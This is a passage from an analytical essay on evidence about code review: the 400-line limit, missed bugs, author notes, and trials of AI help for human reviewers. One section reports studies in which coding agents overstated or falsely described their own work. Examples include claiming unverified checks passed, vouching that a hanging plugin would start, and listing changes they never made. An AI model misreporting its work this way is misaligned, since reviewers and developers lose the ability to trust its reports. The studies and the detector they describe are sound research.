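Cohen turns only after this derivation to other studies, in which performance drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work. That drop may well be real, but the article also counts the agreement as support for the credibility of the Cisco study. The agreement doesn't provide that support, because the derivation is faulty.

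#### How the rule spread

SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* still recommends the limit, and some later versions of the claim are stronger than the original. A description of one SmartBear white paper puts defect density at almost zero above 400 lines. Another SmartBear paper claims a yield of 70–90%, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many defects were present. Atlassian's *code review best practices* says most bugs are found in the first 200 lines. That claim is about where in a change reviewers find bugs, whereas Cohen plotted the size of whole reviews.

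*Modern Code Review*, an online textbook chapter, states that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. It attributes this to a study by Mariotto and colleagues, but the study's abstract does not support the claim, because it mentions no count of defects by size. *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025) did examine 212,687 pull requests, as the chapter says. It scored their quality automatically against six software engineering competencies, and had 38 professionals assess descriptions that language models had written.

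Even a correct figure of this kind wouldn't identify the best size. If size had no effect and 70% of a project's changed lines arrived in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, about 70% of the detected defects would be there too.

### Position and number of files in 182 projects

Researchers can also look for missed defects by examining later bug fixes. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026) does this for 330,343 merged pull requests that each changed at least two files, drawn from 182 open-source projects.

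For each file, the researchers looked at the next pull request that changed it. If that pull request had a commit that changed the file and whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they labelled the file as having had a latent bug. For example, a pull request to the to-do list application might change `screen.py`. If the next pull request to change that file did so in a commit called "Fix crash on empty list", the first review would count as having missed a bug in `screen.py`.

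| Files compared | Share with a latent bug |
|---|---|
| First in the list | 56.7% |
| Thirtieth in the list | 61.5% |
| In pull requests with 2 or 3 files | over 60% |
| In pull requests with 10 files | 35.1% |
| In pull requests with 20 or more files | over 59% |

These rates are too high to take literally because the sample contains only files that a later pull request changed again. Of those 756,814 files, 57% got the label. The researchers' counts of pull requests by size imply that at least 1.7 million files were changed originally, so more than half were left out. If none of the missing files had bugs, the overall rate would be at most 26%.

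The label is also imprecise, because the next fix to a file may concern an old bug in a function that the earlier pull request never touched. The researchers had two experienced developers check 384 commit messages, and the labels agreed with their judgments at least 96% of the time. This check shows that the keywords identify bug fixes, but not that the previous change introduced the bug or that its reviewer could have seen it. The researchers call the label a proxy and describe their results as associations.

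#### Files listed later

The link between a file's position and missed bugs is very weak. Files with a latent bug had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen file with a latent bug would be further down its list than a randomly chosen file without one about 51% of the time. Such a small difference is statistically significant only because the sample is huge.

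Much or even all of the rise from 56.7% to 61.5% could reflect the size of the pull request rather than the file's position. A file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files, and files in pull requests of 20 or more files have a rate above 59% overall. First files come from pull requests of every size. The reported tests of position don't hold size constant.

Alphabetical order also tends to put tests late in the list, and programmers who fix a bug often add a test for it. The test file would then get the latent-bug label even if nothing was wrong with it. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis on program files alone, but that would still include tests. They didn't adjust for how complex each file was or how often people changed it.

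The project histories add little support for an effect of position. But they don't contradict the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which reviewers caught more planted bugs in the first file than in the last, because a loose label would make a real effect harder to detect.

#### The dip near ten files

The researchers suggest that reviewers get too little context from a pull request with two or three files and have too much to keep in mind with 20. They advise against treating ten files as the ideal size.

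That caution is wise, because the dip comes from ten-file pull requests, and the published test statistic implies that their files make up less than 5% of the sample. A few projects with routine ten-file updates, such as changing a version number everywhere, could produce a dip like this. Small pull requests also have different purposes from larger ones. If many of them fix troublesome code, the same files will soon need another fix, however well reviewers read the first one.

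#### How comments thin out

Each extra file in a pull request reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. Ten extra files would therefore cut those odds to about 40% of their original value (0.913^10). Odds aren't probabilities, so the fall in probability depends on the starting point. If a file in a two-file pull request had a 30% chance of receiving a comment, a file in a twelve-file pull request would have about a 15% chance.

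In that example, reviewers of the larger pull request would comment on more files on average (about 1.8, compared with 0.6), but they would also leave more files without comments (about ten, compared with 1.4). Some of those files probably need no comments, because large pull requests often repeat a mechanical edit across many files. The result fits the idea that reviewers spread their attention more thinly over larger changes, but it doesn't show how much of this is harmful.

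Files that later had a bug fix were slightly more likely to have received comments, with 17% higher odds after adjusting for the size of the pull request. The researchers call this an "attention-effectiveness gap", since visible activity in a review doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch the bugs. This doesn't show that comments are useless, because reviewers have good reason to comment more on risky code.

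### Missed security defects and reviewers' workload

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebooks. They searched 404,878 reviews for comments with security-related words, checked the results by hand, and identified 516 reviews that had caught a defect. For the missed defects, they traced security bugs that the project had fixed later back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved. Because they collected the two groups separately, the study can show how the groups differ but not what share of security defects reviewers catch.

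The number of directories a change touched best distinguished reviews that caught the defect from reviews that missed it. The odds ratio was 0.76, so the odds of catching the defect were roughly a quarter lower for each extra directory. But the number of directories was so closely correlated with the numbers of files and changed lines that the researchers kept only the directory count in their statistical model. The result may therefore reflect the size of a change as much as how widely it was scattered.

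The type of defect also mattered. Reviewers missed 72 of 81 failures to check input properly and 62 of 65 cases in which the program used a resource after releasing it, but they caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers do well when a few lines reveal the problem and badly when they need to understand more of the program. This resembles the jEdit result for delocalized defects. The search for caught defects may exaggerate the contrast, because its search words included the names of some dangerous functions, such as `strcpy`, which made those catches easy to find.

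Reviewers who had done more reviews for the project were more likely to miss a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may grow tired or have less time for each change, or that spotting security problems takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't build. They counted all of a person's earlier reviews, not how many were waiting that week, so the result is weak evidence about workload. Familiarity with the code seemed to help, since reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's past reviews were more likely to catch the defect.

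In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko and colleagues examined workload more directly at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They found that 54% of reviews had missed at least one bug, and that reviewers' workload and experience were both associated with whether a review missed any. A review that caught nine bugs out of ten would still count toward the 54%, so the figure doesn't mean that reviewers miss half of all bugs.

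### Review activity and defects after release

If careful review prevents bugs, code that gets more of it should have fewer defects after release, other things being equal. Two studies summarised by Doğan support this. McIntosh and colleagues found that commits with little participation from reviewers were more likely to have post-release defects. Thompson and Wagner, using data from 3,126 GitHub projects, linked high review coverage and participation to fewer later issues.

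Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated McIntosh's analysis of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* They used the same data and methods but couldn't confirm that review measures predict defects. They then applied the methods to Google's Chrome browser. In both projects, the apparent influence of review changed from one release to the next and depended on which measures the analysts kept in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Past defects, the size of a module and who wrote it had the strongest relationship with later defects.

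The effects of these measures are hard to separate because the measures are correlated. Troublesome parts of a program have more past bugs, more changes and more reviewers, and any of these can appear to predict the next bug in a statistical model. Krutauz and colleagues mapped the relationships among the measures and found no direct link between review and post-release defects. For instance, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those earlier defects, rather than the lack of discussion, predicted new ones.

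The measures included the number of rushed reviews, defined as those faster than 200 lines an hour. Because the results were unstable, this data doesn't firmly support speed limits either. Review may still prevent bugs, because a project that gives its riskiest components the most review could see no correlation between review and bugs even if every review helped.

### No established line limit

Researchers would have to show that reviewers find a fairly steady share of known defects in changes of up to 400 lines, and a clearly smaller share in larger ones, to establish 400 lines as a threshold, preferably in several codebases. These records can't show that because they don't include the total number of defects in the code under review. The jEdit experiment used known defects, but it compared one very small change with two much larger ones, so it supports making changes smaller but doesn't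 show where a limit would be.

There may be no single size limit for a reviewable change. *Modern Code Review* cites Cohen's own book for the point that 400 lines of a well-documented interface can take far less effort to review than a 50-line patch to a complex parallel algorithm.

When a change exceeds 400 lines, a team can still check whether it mixes several purposes or includes edits the task didn't need. Giving a coding agent 400 lines as a limit would be risky, because the agent could meet it by splitting one feature in half, which might put the two parts of a delocalized defect in different pull requests.

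## How descriptions and author notes relate to review

In some of the Cisco reviews behind the 200-to-400-line rule, authors wrote notes to guide their reviewers, and reviewers logged far fewer defects in those changes. Writing the notes may have led authors to fix their own mistakes, or reading them may have made reviewers less careful. Which explanation is right matters for coding agents because they can write fluent notes without checking anything.

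### Author notes at Cisco

Cohen reports on AgileConnection that about 15% of the reviews had author notes, which were written for reviewers and kept separate from the comments in the code. According to Cohen's book, as quoted on mikeconley.ca, authors use these notes to tell reviewers which files to look at first and to justify each edit. Reviewers never recorded more than 30 defects per thousand lines in reviews with at least one note.

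Cohen considered two explanations. Authors who retrace their steps for a reader may notice and fix mistakes before the review starts. Alternatively, a reviewer who reads "here's where I call foo()" may confirm that the call is there and never ask whether it should be. An invented 200-line change shows why the defect counts can't settle the matter:

| | Authors catch their own mistakes | Reviewers check less |
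|---|---|---|
| Defects before the author writes notes | 10 | 10 |
| Defects the author fixes | 6 | 0 |
| Defects reviewers find | 2 of 4 | 2 of 10 |
| Defects logged per thousand lines | 10 | 10 |
| Defects left in the merged code | 2 | 8 |

To choose between the two explanations, Cohen's team read a random sample of 300 reviews with notes. In many, reviewers argued with the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the codebase, so Cohen concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes.

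The sample shows that at least some reviewers still thought about the code when it came with author notes. It doesn't show that writing the notes led authors to fix anything, which would require comparing the code before and after they wrote them. It also can't show how closely the same reviewers would have read the code without notes. Careful programmers may both write more notes and make fewer mistakes, in which case requiring notes from everyone would achieve little.

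### Notes written by an agent

A person who explains why `on_drop` passes `event.end` first has to look at the call and may notice that it's wrong, but a language model can write a plausible explanation from the task description alone.

Agents can catch some of their own mistakes when asked to look for them. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of real pull requests in which the second fixed a defect that the first had introduced. Agents did the task from the first pull request without being told about the defect, and the researchers ran the tests from both pull requests on the result. Three models also reviewed their finished code with their coding tool's own review command and fixed the problems they found.

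| Model | Did the task and avoided the defect, before → after self-review | Did the task, before → after self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% → 35.8% | 77.8% → 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% → 24.1% | 84.4% → 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% → 18.4% | 59.9% → 57.1% |

Self-review prevented some defects but also broke some working code. Every defect in the benchmark had already survived review in a real project, so the low rates don't show that agents check their work worse than people do. The agents also weren't writing notes for a reader, so the experiment shows only what deliberate checking can achieve.

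Agents often report more than they have established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from agents to developers and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. For instance, one agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung. The reports and claims came from chat messages, not pull request descriptions, in sessions that developers had chosen to share.

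Narrower definitions give lower rates. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted runs in which an agent marked its work as verified without a relevant check after its last edit. This happened in 22 of 510 runs (4%) in one arm of the experiment and 32 of 510 (6%) in the other. An AI assistant made these judgments, with no independent human annotators. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

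Developers notice some of the errors in agents' accounts of their own work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. Of these episodes, 23% involved a false account of the agent's own work. That share grew over time, even as developers' objections became rarer overall.

Cohen's inference therefore doesn't carry over to agents. An agent's note is evidence of checking only if the reviewer can see what the agent ran and the results. Software can do part of the reviewer's work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the model it uses was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

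### Eight elements of a description

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) lists eight elements recommended for descriptions, drawn from 22 guides for programmers: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, a link to the related issue, the kind of feedback the author wants, the order in which to read the files, a description of the tests, and screenshots.

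The researchers then used a language model to label the descriptions of about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. The data end in 2019, so they describe human authors. The analysis leaves out screenshots because they suit only visual changes, and reasons because only 30% of the model's "reason" labels were correct. The table shows the results for the other six after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience.

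| Element | Share of pull requests | Odds ratio for merging | Stayed open longer | More comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 55% | 1.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of the code | 55% | 1.21* | Yes | No clear link |
| Link to an issue | 45% | 1.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of feedback wanted | 16% | 1.72* | Yes | Yes |
| Reading order | 6% | 0.35 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Account of tests | 14% | 1.01 | No clear link | Yes |

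Only the two odds ratios marked with an asterisk are statistically significant both with and without the adjustments. The paper says that pull requests asking for a particular kind of feedback were 64–72% "more likely" to be merged, but those figures are increases in the odds. If 80% of pull requests without such a request were merged, an odds ratio of 1.72 would mean that 87% of those with one were merged. The 87% may be too high, because the coefficient printed beside the 1.72 implies an odds ratio of 1.39, which would give 85%. With the same 80% baseline, the merge rate for pull requests that explain the code would be 83%.

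Google and Atlassian tell authors that good descriptions speed up review, but four of the six elements were associated with pull requests staying open longer, and none was clearly associated with shorter times. Authors explain more when a change is large or complex, and the adjustments may not fully account for that, so the association doesn't mean that explanations slow reviewers down.

Pirouzkhah and colleagues also surveyed 64 developers, 57 of whom gave valid answers. The developers most often rated the purpose of a change, the reason for it and the issue link as important. Explanations of code and tests ranked in the middle. The reading order and requests for a particular kind of feedback ranked lowest, even though those requests were most strongly associated with merging. Such requests may be useful for only a few changes, or authors who make them may be more willing to stay and respond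 to the feedback.

### What agents write in their descriptions

Four studies from 2026 use AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests, mostly from the first half of 2025. They therefore describe much older agents than those in the self-review experiments.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the styles of five agents. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists, GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many blocks of code, and Cursor wrote plain, polite text. The researchers report that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses.

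That association depends heavily on Codex because there were only five agents to compare. Half of Codex's pull requests closed within about a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a description and check the code against it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that people more often merged pull requests from Codex and Cursor without any interaction. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), agent-written pull requests were more likely than human ones to be merged by whoever submitted them. The speed probably had more to do with how people used Codex than with the headings in its descriptions.

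#### How closely descriptions match the code

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used language models to score how similar descriptions were in meaning to their diffs. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than humans', averaging 0.94 versus 0.93 with one model and 0.83 versus 0.78 with another.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described single commits better than people did (0.72 against 0.68) but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). They scored each commit message by comparing it with one that another model had generated from the diff, which may favour a machine's writing style. They scored each pull request description by comparing it with the commit messages, not the code.

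Similarity also doesn't measure whether a description is true. A description of the to-do list change could falsely state that `on_drop` passes the starting position first. It would share nearly all its words with a true description, so it would probably get a similar score.

#### Descriptions that misstate the change

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) flagged 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%) for outright mismatches between description and code. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

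The researchers' score checks whether the length of the description suits the amount of code, whether the kinds of files it mentions are in the diff, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The score can't detect a false statement about what the code does. On 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 55% of the misleading descriptions, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not misleading. The true rate of misleading descriptions could therefore be well above 1.7%.

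The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45%, the description listed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained placeholder text.

Of the 406 flagged pull requests, 28.3% were merged, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the flagged pull requests, only eight of which were merged. For the other four agents, the published figures imply merge rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest. The paper advises reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some flagged pull requests may have been abandoned early.

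Flagged pull requests that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. A few cases raise the 55.8-hour average considerably. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged pull requests and implies an average of about 34 hours for those 112, so the other three must have averaged around 850 hours.

### One change, two descriptions

An agent could describe the to-do list change file by file:

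```
Add drag-and-drop reordering

- tasks.py: add move_task(), which checks the positions
  and moves a task
- screen.py: replace the "not supported" message with a
  call to move_task()
```

Or it could state the intent, the main risk, the evidence and what it left unchecked:

```
Let users reorder tasks by dragging

Intent: a dragged task should end up where the user drops it.
Risk: move_task() expects the starting position first. If
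on_drop() passes the positions the other way round, the
wrong task will move.
Evidence: one test calls move_task() directly and moves the
first of three tasks to third place. It passed on the final code.
Not checked: dragging in the running application, positions
past the end of the list, and whether the application saves
the new order.
```

The file-by-file summary matches the diff, so a reviewer who compares them could approve the change with both defects. The other description points to the call with the swapped positions and shows that the test never ran that call. It also mentions positions past the end of the list, where the program crashes. An agent that wrote the sentence about risk might check the call and fix it before review, which is the benefit Cohen attributed to author notes.

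The data don't show that the longer description is better. Its statement of intent matches "purpose" in the list of eight elements, which developers value but which had no clear link with merging. Its evidence matches the account of tests, which was associated with more comments but not more merging. Risk and unchecked items aren't on the list. The file-by-file summary is an explanation of the code, one of the two elements that were associated with merging.

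Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state the conditions of each check and what remains unverified, but they haven't tested how this affects readers. A list of unchecked items could lead reviewers to look only at those items.

### A planned experiment on explanation

All these findings about descriptions are associations, because authors chose what to write. The studies also measured merging, delay and comments, not the share of defects that reviewers found. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* leaves for future work the question of which evidence improves the review of AI-written changes.

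The closest experiment studied explanations from an AI reviewer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject them. Participants trusted the AI most when it gave full explanations, but agreed with it most often (89% of the time) when it gave only review comments. Neither measure shows whether participants made the right decision.

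Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, plan a more direct test. Developers will review agent-written changes in four conditions:

1. the diff alone
2. the diff with the prompt that produced it
3. the diff with a short summary of the rationale
4. the diff with the full record of the agent's session

The researchers will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions to accept or reject, and review time. Comparing the rationale with the diff alone would show whether a short explanation helps, and comparing the rationale with the full record would show whether more detail is worth the extra reading. Several companies already save session records. Treude and Baltes looked at 22 documents that complained about losing the history behind agents' code, and found none that tested whether such records help reviewers find defects. No results from the experiment appear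 to have been published by early December 2026.

It is unclear from the published plan whether any of the rationales will be wrong. Including some wrong ones would test Cohen's worry that reviewers check only what the author tells them. If Cohen is right, reviewers given a wrong rationale should find fewer defects than reviewers who see only the diff.

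## Trials of AI assistance for human reviewers

An AI reviewer can comment on a change within minutes, but whether this helps a team whose agents write more code than people can read depends on how the human reviewer uses the comments. In the trials so far, AI help has not saved reviewers time, and people given an AI review tended to focus on the code it flagged. The controlled trials all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models, and some of the results depend heavily on how good the AI's advice was.

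### The experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs in Java or Python, such as a maze generator and a tic-tac-toe game. Participants read whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, not diffs. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 programs. Most affected maintainability, and the rest were functional defects. The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

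- no AI review
- a review by GPT-4
- a complete review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers wrote themselves but presented as automatic

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review participants received | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
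| Mean time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

The 50% figures are medians. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% of the planted issues on average, so the reviewers who received them added very few others.

Participants given a GPT-4 review found about 4.7 issues themselves, not counting those they kept from it, compared with 7.7 for participants working alone. Part of that gap is harmless, because participants didn't need to report problems that GPT-4 had already found. But the lines they commented on also suggest *anchoring*, in which people base their judgment on the first information they see. Reviews written without AI covered 484 different lines in total, while those that started from GPT-4's covered only 371, despite containing about 50% more issues.

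Many of the additional issues GPT-4 found were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional ones 1.6. In one case GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already clear. It also missed a bug where the code converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

The experiment was too small to rule out that AI help changes how many of the planted issues people find. In the published model, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is roughly 0.5 to 2. If people working alone find 50% of the issues, people with GPT-4's help might find from 33% to 66%. The longer times with AI could also be due to chance, but they don't suggest that AI saves time.

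The complete review gives the best indication of how a stronger model might affect reviewers. Participants kept almost everything in it, so their effectiveness rose to nearly 100%, but they still had to check each comment against the code and finished no sooner. Every planted issue it listed was real, so this condition didn't test whether people would reject a strong model's occasional false claims.

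Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. This would keep the AI review from influencing their first reading but would take more time. Tufano and colleagues didn't test this approach.

#### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication with newer models by early December 2026. In October, the future work listed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still included controlled studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kamalı and colleagues had called in May for comparisons of human-only, AI-only and combined review.

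Two other experiments are relevant to anchoring. In one by Spadini and colleagues, cited by Tufano and colleagues, seeing existing review comments helped 85 participants find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, so directing attention can help as well as harm. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code labelled as LLM-generated, although 20 participants (62.5%) said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code the same way. Reviewers may not notice when a label or comment changes where they look.

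### Meta's trials of AI-written fixes

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024. When a human reviewer commented on a change, GPT-4o wrote a fix for the author to apply, and the review tool displayed it under the comment. Both trials compared this with having no AI fixes. Reviewers saw the fixes in the first trial, but in the second the tool collapsed them for reviewers, who could choose to expand them.

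| Change compared with no AI fixes | Fixes displayed to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time from submission to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

The paper's text reports a 5.5% increase in viewing time, with the same p-value as time in review, which looks like a copying error. Either way, the fixes slowed reviewers down. Reviewers told the researchers they felt compelled to check any AI fix before approving a change. Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more fixes, even if people only looked at them.

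Collapsing the fixes apparently had little effect on how often authors applied them. Authors applied a fix for 10.5% of the comments that called for one, compared with 10.7% in the first trial.

The trials don't establish that collapsing the fixes solved the problem. The p-value for viewing time in the second trial implies a 95% confidence interval from about a 4% decrease to a 7% increase, which includes the increase in the first trial. Also, no one randomly assigned reviewers to see displayed or collapsed fixes in the same period. Still, the reviewers' explanation makes it likely that collapsing helped.

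The trials suggest that everything on the screen takes up a reviewer's attention, even when it's meant for someone else. They didn't measure whether the extra checking caught any bad fixes, so the added time may not have been wasted. But an agent that adds a long summary, a log and a list of alternatives to its pull request gives the reviewer more to read, so it should expand by default only what helps someone judge the change.

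### Explanations, and when to offer them

In Gao and colleagues' explanation experiment, 34 people each judged nine pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. Each pull request changed fewer than 55 lines. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one, and participants saw three pull requests with each level of explanation.

| What participants saw | Mean trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI | Mean time per change |
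|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus explanations attached to highlighted code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

The AI's recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so participants who agreed with the AI also reproduced that decision. Adding review comments seems to have raised agreement by 22 percentage points compared with a recommendation alone. But a participant who copied every recommendation without reading any code would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice.

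People agreed with the advice less when it came with the fullest explanations than when they saw comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to, which would be useful if the advice were wrong. The difference isn't statistically significant after correction (p = 0.06), and a faulty shuffle paired some pull requests with some conditions too often, so differences between the pull requests may explain part of it.

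Most participants can't have read all the comments and explanations. The review comments averaged 320 words per change, and the extra explanations added another 473. Reading both at 240 words a minute would take over three minutes, longer than most participants spent on the whole task. The explanations appeared only when participants pointed at highlighted code, so many probably went unread.

#### Upfront or on demand

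Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared two ways of offering AI help to code reviewers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests, one with an assistant that began with a summary and possible concerns, and one with an assistant that answered only when asked. The researchers designed the second version partly to avoid the anchoring that Tufano and colleagues had found.

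Participants generally preferred to have the AI's review upfront, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, though they also raised problems with trust and false alarms. A summary may well help someone who doesn't know the code. But the preference shows which tool people would use, not which would help them catch more defects, because the researchers didn't count defects and people are poor judges of what steers their attention. In the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, for example, most participants didn't think a file's position had affected them.

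### How often authors act on AI comments

Far more data exist on what code authors do with AI comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025, in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). They counted a suggested edit as adopted if the code author's next version moved closer to the suggestion and the edit was still in the merged code.

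| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested edits | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adoption rate | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Edits adopted (approximate) | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Edits not adopted (approximate) | 11,200 | 73,400 |

AI reviewers therefore contributed about as many adopted edits as people did, but also more than six times as many unadopted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad suggestion and how serious the problems fixed by good ones are, which the adoption rate doesn't measure.

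Human reviewers can withhold approval, which gives authors a reason to comply, so the gap in adoption rates also doesn't mean that AI suggestions are three times worse. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply. Some authors may have considered the comment and rejected it, and others may never have read it.

Including comments without a suggested edit, 48% of conversations led directly to a related change in the merged code when people reviewed human-written code, compared with 25% when an AI reviewed it. Adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did, so a team that applies them freely could end up with more to review.

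#### What "resolved" means

Companies have reported much higher figures. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates that developers at Google changed their code to resolve about 40% of the comments from AutoCommenter, a tool that checks code against Google's best-practice guides. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes an AI reviewer at Beko, a home appliance manufacturer. Developers there gave its comments on 38 pull requests an average rating of 3.46. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a resolution rate of 73.8% from that deployment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60–70% of comments from language models remained unresolved.

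These rates differ partly because they measure different things. A thread can count as resolved because someone closed it or because the lines under the comment changed, whether or not anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. Reformatting the function makes the reviewer's comment outdated but doesn't fix the bug. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so the reviewer's test, which used -3, passes.

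Alenezi then simulated revision histories for 441 such problems. A rule that treated a problem as resolved once its lines had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. That figure depends on how Alenezi built the simulation, so it doesn't estimate the error in Beko's rate or anyone else's. The simulation does show why a company shouldn't assume that a high resolution rate means most of the problems were fixed.

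### Filtering changes and guiding readers

A team can use AI review as a *filter*, so that people read only some changes, or as a *guide* that directs them to particular lines. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does both. One part, Spotlight, uses Claude Opus 4.5 to pick out up to five regions of a diff that most need scrutiny. Another estimates how far an agent's code has drifted from what the developer asked for. If drift is low and Spotlight flags nothing, the author can vouch for the change and merge it without waiting for another person's review.

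#### Spotlight as a guide

The researchers tested Spotlight on 208 AI-assisted changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. Its top five findings included the location of a known problem in 9.8% of these changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's previous AI reviewer. Some of its other findings may have been real problems that the reviewers had missed, but the benchmark would count these as mistakes. Someone who read only the highlighted regions would still have missed the known problem in about nine out of ten changes.

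AI reviewers also differ in the kinds of problems they point out. Of the comments from Meta's previous AI reviewer, 31% were about best practices and 2% were about security, compared with 7% and 19% of comments from people. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the human sample contained only comments that had led to changes. In the open-source data from Zhong and colleagues, 99% of the comments sampled from Cursor were about defects, compared with 20% of those from Claude Code.

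A guide that only marks existing lines also can't point to missing code, such as a step that saves the to-do list's new order. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found a similar weakness in AI reviews of the instruction files that projects write for coding agents. Missing content was the subject of 25% of human reviewers' comments but only 5% of AI reviewers'. Three AI reviewers together reproduced only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised about the same changes. The rate could be quite different for code.

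#### Spotlight as a filter

Spotlight's scores imply that, as a filter, it flagged 58% of the changes with a known problem and 38% of those without one. The older reviewer flagged 24% and 5%. The gap between the two rates is about 20 percentage points for both tools, so the difference is mainly that Spotlight flags more changes, although the paper credits it with being better at telling the two groups apart.

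Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 100 of which have a problem that a human reviewer would notice. If people read only the changes Spotlight flags, they would read about 400 and miss 42 of the 100 problems. If they read 400 changes chosen at random, they would miss 60. Spotlight does better than chance, but it misses too many problems to justify skipping the changes it doesn't flag.

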